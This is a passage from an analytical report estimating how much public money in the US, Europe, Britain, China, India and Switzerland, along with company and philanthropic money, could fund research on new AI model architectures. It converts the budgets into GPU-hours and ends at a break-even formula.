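COSSA, an association of social science organisations, counts this as a 3.4% cut from $9.06 billion. But NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) puts the 2025 budget at $8.83 billion, because $234 million for building research facilities never became available. On that basis, the cut was less than 1%.

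For 2027 the administration has requested $3.96 billion for NSF, plus $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, for a total of $4.86 billion. Congress more than doubled the previous request, so the new one is a poor forecast of what NSF will receive. AAU, an association of research universities, asks for $9.9 billion in *The NSF Drives Innovation and Keeps America Competitive*.

Researchers may not receive money promptly even when Congress approves it. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported in April that NSF was making unusually few new awards in all its main divisions. The agency was behind even its pace in 2025, when federal science agencies cancelled thousands of grants.

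NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in 2025. For 2024, NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives $636 million, and AAU puts the agency's yearly AI spending at $700 million. A 52% rise from $636 million in one year is surprising, since NSF's whole budget shrank slightly. New programmes may explain part of it, but the later document also describes the category as AI "including machine learning, autonomy, and related foci", so NSF may have started to count more of its existing work.

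NSF also warns that its AI total may overlap with other topics, so adding it to the agency's totals for quantum computing or biotechnology could count the same grant twice.

The most detailed breakdown compares the 2024 plan with the administration's request for 2026:

| Part of NSF | AI spending planned for 2024 | AI spending requested for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | $342 million | $285 million |
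| Engineering | $78 million | $83 million |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | $73 million | $90 million |
| Technology and partnerships | $72 million | $72 million |
| Education | $35 million | $35 million |
| Biology and geosciences | $22 million | $74 million |
| Social sciences and other | $13 million | $16 million |
| Total | $636 million | $655 million |

The total would have risen by 3%, but computer science would have lost 17% of its AI money, while biology and geosciences would have received more than three times as much. This would have shifted money from research on AI towards its use in other sciences. The division by directorate is only a rough guide, because mathematicians also study how neural networks learn and computer scientists build tools for biologists.

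The administration requested the same total, $655.23 million, for 2027. It also wanted to cut the computer science directorate's whole budget to $346 million. If the directorate's AI spending stayed at the $285 million in the previous request, about $62 million would be left for all other computer science. Across all fields, NSF expected to make 2,100 new research grants under the 2027 request, compared with 5,800 in its plan for 2025.

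### How much of it could pay for architecture research

NSF publishes no figure for its spending on AI architectures. Its 2027 budget request lists about a dozen areas of basic AI research, including computer vision, robotics and cybersecurity. One is "next-generation hardware and architectures beyond deep learning", which also covers computer chips and may exclude hybrid architectures, since they are still deep learning.

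NSF's computer science directorate received 54% of the agency's AI money in 2024. If its share was the same in 2025 and it divided the money evenly among a dozen areas, each area received about $43 million, or 4.5% of NSF's AI total. The real division is certainly uneven, and some money for architecture projects may come from grants for machine learning or language technology. For architecture research, 1% to 5% of the total, or $10 million to $48 million a year, seems a reasonable estimate, but it is not based on measured spending.

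The National AI Research Institutes show how much AI funding goes to applications. NSF lists 22 institutes supported in 2025, while AAU counts 29. Judging by their names, two of the 22 are closest to architecture research: the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning at the University of Texas and Columbia University's institute for artificial and natural intelligence. Others work on optimisation and dynamic systems, which could also lead to new architectures. Most of the rest apply AI to subjects such as education, astronomy, chemistry and computer networks.

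In a recent funding round, NSF and two companies, Capital One and Intel, put $100 million into five institutes and a central hub. The institutes' subjects include mental health, new materials and drug development. These awards normally last about five years, so each institute receives at most $4 million a year. At that rate, the two institutes whose work is closest to AI architecture would together receive about $8 million a year. That money is already included in NSF's AI total.

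The Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science project may contribute to architecture research, although its purpose is to produce useful models for biology and materials science. The five-year project has $75 million from NSF, or $15 million a year, and $77 million from NVIDIA. The Allen Institute for AI leads the project, which develops open models for scientists. Its work on *Olmo Hybrid* gave the institute the staff and software to test a new layer in these models.

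NSF pays for computing through several other budgets. Its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which supports shared research computing, spent $249 million in 2025, according to NSF (2026). That excludes the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, for which the 2027 request includes $81 million for construction. Both serve every field of science, so counting their full cost as AI spending would greatly overstate what AI researchers receive, but leaving them out would ignore machines those researchers use.

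### NAIRR and its operations centre

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models from government agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had served about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

That month NSF announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The centre will receive $35 million in total over five years, an average of $7 million a year, although some sources give $35 million as the yearly sum. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for applications, offered one award of up to $35 million for up to five years, and Bruch confirms the five-year total.

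None of the award will pay for architecture experiments directly. The call rules out spending it on the centre's own research projects or on the computers that run other researchers' projects. The centre will run a website, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the money comes from the agency's normal appropriations, so it doesn't add to NSF's budget.

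Skinner, of the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, reports that NSF awarded $400 million over four years, or about $100 million a year, to 20 "programmable cloud laboratories". Some reports attribute this $400 million to NAIRR, but NSF lists the laboratories separately. It describes them as AI-enabled laboratories for testing new technologies. The money is unlikely to pay for training new language models.

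The 2026 appropriation includes $30 million for NAIRR, according to COSSA and the University of Colorado. If the operations centre's $7 million comes out of that, $23 million is left. If all of it went to H100s at the late-November price, it would buy about 7.8 million GPU-hours, or 33 runs of the 7-billion-parameter example, to be shared among all the fields that use NAIRR. The federal task force that designed NAIRR had proposed $2.6 billion over six years, an average of more than $430 million a year.

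The pilot has depended heavily on donated computing, which is not included in that $30 million. NSF reports that the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 GPU-hours. These are worth about $3 million. A long scaling study needs a firmer commitment, because a company may not repeat its donation.

NSF has also started a $100 million programme for state and regional AI computing hubs. It expects states, universities, companies and philanthropists to contribute, so the total announced for a hub may combine federal money with contributions that also appear in other budgets.

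### The Department of Energy and DARPA

The largest recent American funding announcement is mostly for AI for science. It came from the Department of Energy, which announced 278 awards totalling up to $5 billion, according to Skinner, in the first main round of the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four.

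The $5 billion is a ceiling and almost certainly covers several years. The department's Office of Science, its main funder of basic research, would receive $7.3 billion in the 2027 request, 13% less than in 2026, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. Its 2026 budget was therefore about $8.4 billion, and paying the full $5 billion in one year would take 60% of it. If the awards last three to five years, they cost at most $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion a year, an average of $3.6 million to $6 million per project.

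The projects address 26 scientific and technical challenges chosen by the department. Most will apply AI to these challenges, which can still lead to new architectures. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed new kinds of attention layer to handle the geometry of molecules. But a design made for proteins or plasma may not help a language model, and we can't tell from the number of awards how many projects will try to develop a new architecture. Assuming that 0% to 1% of the funding goes to general-purpose architectures, the total is at most $17 million a year.

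The Department of Energy also has a long-standing programme for advanced computing research, which had a budget of $1,036 million in 2025. The department's *FY 2026 Advanced Scientific Computing Research Budget Request* proposed $20 million less. The programme funds supercomputers, networks, mathematics and software for all the department's sciences. Academic groups can apply for time on the largest machines through INCITE, which allocates up to 60% of the machines' hours, but AI projects must compete with simulations of stars, materials and the climate.

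For 2027 the administration has proposed a new Office of AI and Quantum, with $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Even if Congress agrees, the money would buy machines, and architecture researchers would benefit only if the laboratories let them apply for a large share of the computing time.

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, can take larger risks than most science agencies because its managers design programmes around a technical goal and can stop paying teams that miss it. Its announcements are hard to turn into a yearly budget. In 2018 it promised more than $2 billion for a campaign called AI Next, but that sum covered several years and included existing programmes, so it would be wrong to add it to NSF's yearly spending. The work included new forms of machine reasoning, and much of it was for military uses.

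### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource lets researchers use public machines for free. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips. The government invested £225 million in it, and the full machine opened in July 2025. If every chip ran all year, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU-hours, enough for 200 runs of the 7-billion-parameter example.

Academic AI researchers can apply for this computing time, but so can start-ups and scientists from other fields. The government also uses some for its own priorities. Its Sovereign AI Fund is offering a million GPU-hours, about 2% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. In 2025 the government promised to expand the Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. It separately promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will serve science in general.

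The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with member states through its EuroHPC programme. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips and costs about €500 million to buy and run for six years, or €83 million a year. At full use, that is roughly €0.40 per GPU-hour, far below the commercial rental price. A large public machine can therefore support more research than its budget suggests, as long as users keep it busy. EuroHPC paid half the cost and German governments the rest, so researchers elsewhere in Europe can compete for only part of its computing time.

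EuroHPC's AI factories are computing centres with staff who help companies and researchers develop AI. By October 2025 the programme had chosen 19. The European Commission puts public investment in supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion from 2021 to 2027, an average of €1.4 billion a year. But EuroHPC chose the first AI factories only in December 2024, so the total must include ordinary supercomputers that governments ordered before then. The factories also give priority to start-ups and small companies, which further reduces the share available to academic AI researchers.

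The planned gigafactories would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund to support up to five of them. The Commission expects private companies to pay much of the cost and to sell computing time. None of the €20 billion should count as academic research funding until an operator reserves a fixed number of hours for universities.

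Two smaller European efforts aim more directly at new approaches to AI: a challenge run by Germany's innovation agency SPRIND and two laboratories backed by UKRI, Britain's main public research funder.

### China, India and Switzerland

China publishes no total that is comparable to NSF's. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018, well below the tens of billions in some popular accounts. That estimate is too old to use for 2026.

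Newer Chinese figures often describe investments or subsidies. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, to buy shares in companies over many years. Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers that reduce the cost of renting computing power. Neither figure shows how much of the money supports new architectures. The best-known Chinese hybrid architectures came from the companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba, so public budgets may reveal little about the country's architecture research.

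India pays for access to chips that private cloud companies own. Its IndiaAI Mission has about ₹10,372 crore ($1.2 billion) over five years, of which 44% is for computing. By late 2025 it had arranged access to about 38,000 chips at an average subsidised price of around ₹65 ($0.75) an hour. Start-ups, students, universities and government bodies can apply. Much of the computing has gone to companies building models for Indian languages, which need a working product more than an untested design.

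Switzerland has shown that a public machine can train a large language model from start to finish. Its Alps supercomputer has 10,752 GH200 chips, which can supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year. In 2023 the country's technical universities launched an initiative with more than 10 million of those hours for AI. The initiative produced Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the cost formula, training it took about 5.9 million GPU-hours, which would cost $17 million at the late-November price.

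Apertus is a transformer. The team changed one function inside its layers and used a new optimiser, but kept attention throughout. This was a sensible choice for a model meant for public use, and it shows why a large allocation for AI doesn't necessarily support a new architecture. With the same computing hours, the team could have trained about 25 models with 7 billion parameters each and compared many designs.

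### Estimated amounts available for architecture research

The shares for architecture research in the table are rough assumptions. They are 1% to 5% where the money or machine is mainly for AI research, and 0% to 1% where it serves all sciences or mostly supports applications. A "large run" is the 7-billion-parameter example, and the machine capacities are calculated as if every chip ran all year.

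| Programme | Yearly amount | Form | Plausibly available for architectures | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's AI spending, 2025 | $965 million | Mostly grants | $10–48 million | NSF gives no figure for architectures |
| NAIRR, 2026 | $30 million, plus donations | Computing and support | $0.3–1.5 million, plus donated hours | Many users work in other sciences |
| Genesis Mission awards | At most $1.0–1.7 billion | Project awards | $0–17 million | Length of awards and choice of methods |
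| Energy Department advanced computing, 2025 | $1.04 billion | Machines and research | $0–10 million | May overlap with Genesis |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 48 million GPU-hours | Computing time | 2–10 large runs | Government and company use |
| JUPITER, Germany and EU | 210 million GPU-hours, €83 million | Computing time | 0–9 large runs | Demand from other sciences |
| Alps, Switzerland | 94 million GPU-hours | Computing time | 0–4 large runs | Size of future AI allocations |
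| IndiaAI Mission | About $240 million | Subsidised computing, models and start-up support | $0–2.4 million | Emphasis on products |
| Canada's public AI computing | C$185 million, C$25 million of it new | Infrastructure | No useful estimate | Rules for access |

For the United States, the rows add up to roughly $10 million to $75 million a year, not counting DARPA and other defence research. The upper end requires every assumption to be generous. Much of the NSF part would pay for students and salaries, leaving less for large training runs.

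A funder who needs a better estimate can calculate one from individual awards. The funder could search NSF's public grant database for terms such as "state-space model", "attention" and "recurrent", read the project summaries to identify relevant awards, and divide each award by its length to get annual spending. The total would replace the assumed 1% to 5% with a figure based on actual grants. EuroHPC and INCITE publish lists of the projects that receive computing time, so the same method works for computing time, measured in GPU-hours instead of dollars.

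## What universities and nonprofit laboratories can obtain

National budgets are a poor guide to what one research group can get. The table gives rough terms for the kinds of support available to a US academic group that wants to test an architecture.

| Route | Typical size | Wait | Length of access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department's own chips | 1–8 GPUs | Up to three days per job | Days, sometimes weeks | Colleagues share the machines |
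| University or state cluster | A few GPUs to a few dozen | Days to weeks | One job at a time | Membership, and sometimes a reviewed proposal |
| National allocation | From a small trial to a large share of a machine | Days for a trial, months for the largest | Usually a year | Eligible institution and a research plan |
| Company cloud credits | $1,000–5,000 | Weeks to months | Usually up to a year | Only that company's services |
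| Nonprofit partner | Part of a large training run | Depends on the partner's plans | One project | The partner must want the result |
| Philanthropic fellowship | $75,000–875,000 | Five months or more | Two to five years | Nomination, usually early in a career |

### Chips that a department or university owns

The best-known figures on academic computing come from a small survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which collected answers from 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, and only 10% had access to H100s. The team recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so researchers who were short of chips may have been more likely to answer. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) nevertheless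 presents one of the survey's results, that 66% rated their computing at three out of five or lower, as a finding about scientists in general.

Larger samples of published papers also suggest that about four GPUs is typical. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that median in the accepted papers it examined from 2022 to 2024. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined language research. Among 2025 papers with full hardware details, it found a median peak speed of 1.248 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, exactly that of four A100s, the chip NVIDIA sold before the H100. The 2020 median was less than a tenth of that. Both studies include papers from companies.

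Four A100s are enough to start testing an architecture. Each has a little under a third of an H100's peak speed. At the same utilisation, the four could train a 340-million-parameter version of a new design and a transformer of the same size, three times each, in about two weeks. A scaling study of both designs would take four to seven months, and one run of the 7-billion-parameter example would take 21 years.

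Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated training times from short tests on academic machines. A transformer with a billion parameters would take 41 days to train on four A100s with default settings, but better software settings cut this to 18. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters would take 133 days on the same chips, compared with 71 for a transformer of that size. That difference could delay a doctoral student by two months, but a company with hundreds of chips would hardly notice it.

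Researchers also have to wait for the chips. One respondent reported delays of up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. For 41% of respondents, the local cluster could not spread a job over several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train.

Buying chips can cost less than renting them for years. In 2024 a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one on AWS for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price excludes electricity and staff, and the buyer has to pay it upfront.

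A university cluster has more chips but also more users. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three. Access rules vary between clusters. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) studied 87 clusters at German institutions and found that ten admit only particular research groups, twelve normally require a peer-reviewed proposal, and nine accept a simple request.

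Some states have pooled money for a larger machine. New York's Empire AI consortium began in 2024 with more than $400 million, of which the state promised up to $275 million. The rest came from the founding universities and private donors, including the Simons Foundation. The first machine is at the University at Buffalo. AI architecture researchers at member universities share the consortium's computing with researchers in medicine, climate and other subjects.

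### Public allocations and the cost of applying

American researchers can also use shared national machines through ACCESS, an NSF programme that has served more than 2,000 institutions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that ACCESS approves small requests quickly, while large ones compete with each other. ACCESS accepts the largest requests only twice a year, so missing a deadline can delay a project by six months. The award that supports the programme ends in 2027, and the National AI Research Resource is still working out its permanent rules, so it would be risky to plan a three-year project around either.

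From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the American universities with the most research activity, made up about 71% of the national machines' users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These universities also do much of the country's research, so the figures don't prove that the allocation is unfair. Even among R1 universities, median spending on computing research in 2024 was $6.1 million in states that have historically received little NSF funding, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere.

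A group with an allocation still needs a grant for salaries. In fiscal year 2025, NSF made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. At that rate, a researcher writes about five proposals for each award, and Allen and Taufer point out that nobody reimburses the work on the unsuccessful ones. In March 2026, the Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science with a first deadline about six weeks later. The short deadline favoured universities that already had teams and administrative staff.

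Researchers in poorer countries have fewer options. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* reports that only 5% of AI researchers in Africa have the computing power for complex AI tasks, and that the rest rely on limited free tools.

### Cloud credits and fellowships

Researchers can use cloud credits to rent chips, on which they can train any model. *After the Award* (2026) also lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes for researchers, but these give credits for using the companies' finished models. Researchers can use such credits to get help with programming, but not to train a new architecture.

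Most cloud grants are small. Google's research programme has offered up to $5,000 to faculty and up to $1,000 to doctoral students. At the October price of a prepaid block on AWS, $5,000 buys about 840 H100-hours, enough to train one model with 1.3 billion parameters.

Fellowships give a researcher more freedom. A Sloan Research Fellowship provides $75,000 over two years, which would cover the computing for two studies like the $37,000 example but leave almost nothing for salaries. A Packard Fellowship provides $875,000 over five years, slightly more than the cost of one 7-billion-parameter run. Both programmes support many sciences and choose from nominated early-career researchers, so a group can't count on either.

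Philanthropy supports far fewer papers than governments do. Only about 15% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample named their type of funder. Of those, about 85% had government money, 29% had company money and 10% had money from charitable foundations, with some having more than one type.

### Whether more computing leads to more successful research

Hao and colleagues tested whether papers that used more computing did better. They identified 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) among 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences. They used a language model to extract hardware details and asked 229 first authors about 312 papers. Institutions with more total computing speed tended to produce papers with more citations, but the number of GPUs was only modestly linked to citations.

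The hardware data have large gaps, since only about 17% of the papers gave the number of GPUs. For 140 papers, the team could compare the published number with the author's answer, and in 46% of these cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some respondents explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper.

The evidence about acceptance is weaker. The study's introduction links GPU access to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, but only one, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers. The team had 613 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers, which used less computing on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

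Chen and colleagues found a small link between the computing hardware used for a paper and its citations. They examined 13,921 papers from three language conferences, of which 5,360 gave both the type and number of GPUs. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of the reported computing speed but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Papers with ten times as much hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, after adjustment for year, venue and topic.

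These studies can't show how much a group would gain from more chips. Well-equipped groups often have more engineers and better-known researchers, which could make computing look more valuable than it is. But projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips never appear in the data, which could have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues measure peak speed, so four GPUs count the same whether a project used them for a day or three months. Better evidence would come from comparing researchers who narrowly won a computing allocation with others who narrowly missed one.

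The results may also understate the needs of architecture research. Only 13% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample focused on pretraining, and those papers reported significantly more GPUs than the others.

*Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, analysed answers from more than 500 AI researchers in the United States and found that they were more concerned about talent and data than computing. But the survey took place in June and July 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*. Researchers who had already chosen projects to suit limited computing may also have felt less need for more.

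Whether an architecture project is limited more by people or by computing depends on its stage. A 1.3-billion-parameter run costs about $2,300, so someone who can write a fast kernel is probably harder to find than the money for chips. At 7 billion parameters, most groups cannot obtain enough computing even if they have the right people.

### What comes with company money

Companies funded 4% of papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. These figures come from *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025), which searched the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers. For papers from 2018 to 2022, the median number of citations was 86 with company funding, 44 with other funding and 10 with no acknowledged funder.

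The citation gap is large, but it doesn't show that company money made the papers better. Companies may choose groups that are already successful. They also fund widely used software, and other researchers cite the papers that introduce it.

Some of the study's other figures overstate the difference. It describes 12% of company-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. That ratio favours small groups, because the index grows more slowly than the number of papers, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest. The study also treats a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations as if it explained 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is usually calculated by squaring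 the correlation, which gives about 1.8%.

The evidence that company-funded research is insular is also weak. Company-funded papers cited each other 2 percentage points more than the average for all types of funding, but the tendency to cite within the group was even stronger among papers with other funding and papers with none.

The form of support may matter as well as its source. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 papers that cited AI models, including many from outside computer science. Papers that acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use a model with downloadable weights. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to use such a model, and more likely by a similar amount to modify a model or build on one.

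A donated chip can run any model, whereas credits tie the researcher to one company's services, so the authors' explanation is plausible. But a researcher who has already chosen a closed model also has a reason to ask its developer for credits, and the authors claim only an association. The link with credits halved when they controlled for model size. It fell to 1.1 points, which could be chance, when they used only papers with complete country data. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits.

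The study offers only indirect evidence about architecture research because it excludes models whose main contribution was a new kind of attention. A researcher who wants to replace a model's layers needs its code and weights, so credits for a closed model are of little use.

Company co-authors may contribute something besides funding. Papers with at least one were 2.7 percentage points more likely to modify or build on a model, even after Trišović and Sivaloganathan allowed for funding and computing support. They suggest that engineering knowledge may explain part of the difference, though industry researchers may also choose such projects more often.

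### The Allen Institute for AI and community projects

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) can train models too large for most universities. It had about 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire, and historically relied on money from the estate of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Its joint award from NSF and NVIDIA added another source of funding. The project's cluster of NVIDIA B300 chips began operating near Austin, Texas, in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) lists Olmo Hybrid among the results the award supported and includes new architectures in its plans.

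Ai2's announcement doesn't offer outsiders time on the cluster, so most of them benefit from what it publishes, which includes the data, code and weights of its models and versions saved during training. A group with a new 7-billion-parameter design can compare it with Olmo 3 and save the $0.7 million that training its own transformer would cost, as long as it uses the same data and settings. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, which is within the range for the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. Publishing failed experiments could therefore spare other groups a lot of computing.

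Despite its grant for computers, the institute still has trouble keeping its researchers. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, and GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him along with Hanna Hajishirzi, Ranjay Krishna and the former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht.

New funding can also be tied to a specific task. According to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026), Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections. This is far more than a typical academic grant of cloud credits, but it won't pay for a new language-model architecture.

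Community projects can also train large models if they find a donor. Bo Peng, an independent developer, started RWKV, a recurrent language model, and volunteers helped improve it. In 2023 the project reached 14 billion parameters using computing power donated by Stability AI, a company best known for image generation. Stability AI ran into financial trouble the next year, so a project that depended on it alone would have needed a new donor.

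### University designs that companies adopted

Several important designs began at universities. Researchers in Montreal introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, with support from Canadian research agencies and public computing centres. Google researchers built the transformer around attention three years later.

Albert Gu at Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao at Princeton introduced Mamba in 2023. It builds on S4, a state-space model from Stanford, whose funders included American government agencies and technology companies. The Mamba paper lists no funder, so outsiders can't tell who paid for its training runs. Based on Khandelwal and colleagues' timings, training the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model would take about 7,100 H100-hours, or $21,000 at the late-November price. NVIDIA later used the next version, Mamba-2, in Nemotron-H, whose final training run cost roughly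 900 times as much.

Gated DeltaNet had a different funder at almost every stage. Public grants and donated computers helped support the original DeltaNet, and the gated version came out of an internship that Songlin Yang, a doctoral student at MIT, did at NVIDIA. Alibaba and Moonshot AI then paid to train large models that use this family of layers. Nobody knows how many other academic designs were abandoned because no company offered an internship or computers.

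In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities can't compete with companies at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging and preserving knowledge. This advice is reasonable for training the largest models. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. The advice applies less well to architectures, since testing Mamba cost far less than turning it into a commercial model.

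Checking companies' work also takes computing power. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text. Researchers attributed much of its success to its training objective until a Google team's controlled experiments in 2023 showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. A university group would need about as many chips to test a new kind of layer this way as to invent one.

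## Comparing public and industry budgets on the same basis

Germany's JUPITER supercomputer costs about $97 million a year. A start-up that spent four times as much on rented chips would get fewer GPU-hours. How much research each budget can support therefore depends on what the money buys as well as the amount.

### From a budget to GPU-hours

The conversion takes five steps:

1. Put the amount into one currency and find the spending for one year.
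2. Take out pay and anything else that does not buy computing.
3. If the funder bought a machine, divide its price by the number of years it will run and add the yearly running cost.
4. Value donated computing at the price the recipient would have paid for the same hours.
5. Divide spending on rented chips by the price of a GPU-hour. For a machine the funder owns, count the hours it supplies.

Exchange rates cause few problems in this comparison. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI spent $34bn on AI last year, says Financial Times* (2026) also gives the $34 billion as €29 billion, which implies about $1.17 per euro. For Chinese companies, Denain and Wu use the 2025 average of 7.2 yuan per dollar. Market exchange rates work well for comparing computing budgets because chips sell at similar prices around the world. They work less well for salaries, since $1 million employs more researchers in India than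 in California.

The choice of year matters much more when a company is growing fast. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If the fourth quarter matches the third, spending for the calendar year will be about $29 billion. Annualizing the third quarter alone gives nearly $40 billion.

The price of an H100-hour also changes. Epoch AI took $2 as the typical price in 2024. At that price, OpenAI's $5 billion in R&D compute spending would have bought 2.5 billion hours, compared with 1.7 billion at the late-November 2026 price of $2.95. Each budget should therefore be divided by the price when the money was spent.

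Research grants go largely on salaries, but a company's spending on R&D compute includes none, so comparing the two directly makes public funding look larger relative to industry's. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025. Most of this was probably the cost of training models, according to Where's Your Ed At. The other $8.6 billion of OpenAI's R&D expense that year was for pay and any computing from other suppliers. Some company accounts also count pay in shares, which uses no cash that year. Grants can also understate a project's cost, because some funders require universities to commit their own facilities or staff before they make an award, as Allen and Taufer point out.

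A machine's annual cost depends on how long it stays useful. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spreading the construction cost over five years and adding the running cost gives a total of $8.5 billion a year. Spreading it over three years raises the total to $13.6 billion a year.

We can roughly estimate the cost per hour from two totals in the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The world's AI data centres have 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity and computing power equal to 17.1 million H100s, which works out to about 580,000 H100s per gigawatt. At that ratio, an H100-hour in our data centre would cost about $1.70 over five years, or $2.70 over three. These figures leave out interest and assume that no chip is ever idle, so they may be too low.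 But a new site would hold more computing power per gigawatt than the world average, which would lower the cost per hour. An owner who keeps the chips busy for five years probably pays much less per hour than someone who rents.

Donors may value the computing time they give at list price, which can overstate its worth. Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR, worth about $3 million at the market price, would be worth $6 million at Amazon's October price for prepaid blocks. If a gift appears in both the donor's and the recipient's budgets, a national total should count it only once.

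### Funders of different sizes on one scale

The table applies these steps to 2026, with rented computing at $2.95 an hour. OpenAI's figure uses the earlier estimate that 60% of its $50 billion computing budget goes to R&D. The research-first laboratory is the earlier example that spends $1 billion over two years. The targeted programme is hypothetical and would spend €100 million over two years, half of it on computing. The university group has four A100s running all year and three doctoral students who each cost $100,000 a year. A "large run" is the 7-billion-parameter example from earlier.

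| Funder | Yearly budget | Part for computing | H100-hours a year | Large runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, R&D | Pay not known | $30 billion | 10.2 billion | 43,000 |
| Research-first laboratory | $500 million | $420 million | 142 million | 600 |
| JUPITER, all sciences | $97 million | $97 million | 210 million | 890 |
| NAIRR, all fields | $30 million | $23 million | 7.8 million | 33 |
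| Targeted architecture programme | $59 million | $29 million | 9.9 million | 42 |
| University group | $333,000 | $33,000 | 11,000 | One in 21 years |

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 provides a check on the first row. If OpenAI used 60% of them for R&D for a full year, they would supply 8.9 billion GPU-hours, close to the figure in the table. OpenAI has probably added chips since then, so it may be getting more GPU-hours and paying less than $2.95 for each.

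JUPITER's hours would cost about $620 million on the rental market, more than six times what the machine costs its owners. But all the sciences share those hours, and if architecture research gets at most 1% of them, as assumed earlier, it receives no more than 2.1 million. The hypothetical programme costs less than JUPITER and gives the field almost five times as many hours, because all of its computing goes to architecture research.

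The research-first laboratory has 14 times as many hours as the targeted programme, though it may spend most of them on data, post-training or a product. It also has far more money than a university department. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of 57 American computing departments in which the 90th percentile for yearly research spending was $45.5 million, up from $28.5 million a year earlier. This covers all of a department's research and is less than a tenth of the laboratory's yearly budget.

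GPU-hours are an incomplete basis for comparing budgets because they don't measure how many chips a group can use at once. Ten million GPU-hours spread over hundreds of separate eight-chip machines would be enough for thousands of small experiments, but a large training run would take at least three years on any one of those machines.

### The break-even share

Even with a much smaller budget, governments could be the main funders of unconventional architectures if companies spent almost nothing on them. The break-even share is the fraction of a company's exploratory computing that would have to go to such architectures to equal public spending on them:

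break-even share = P / (R × (1 − f))

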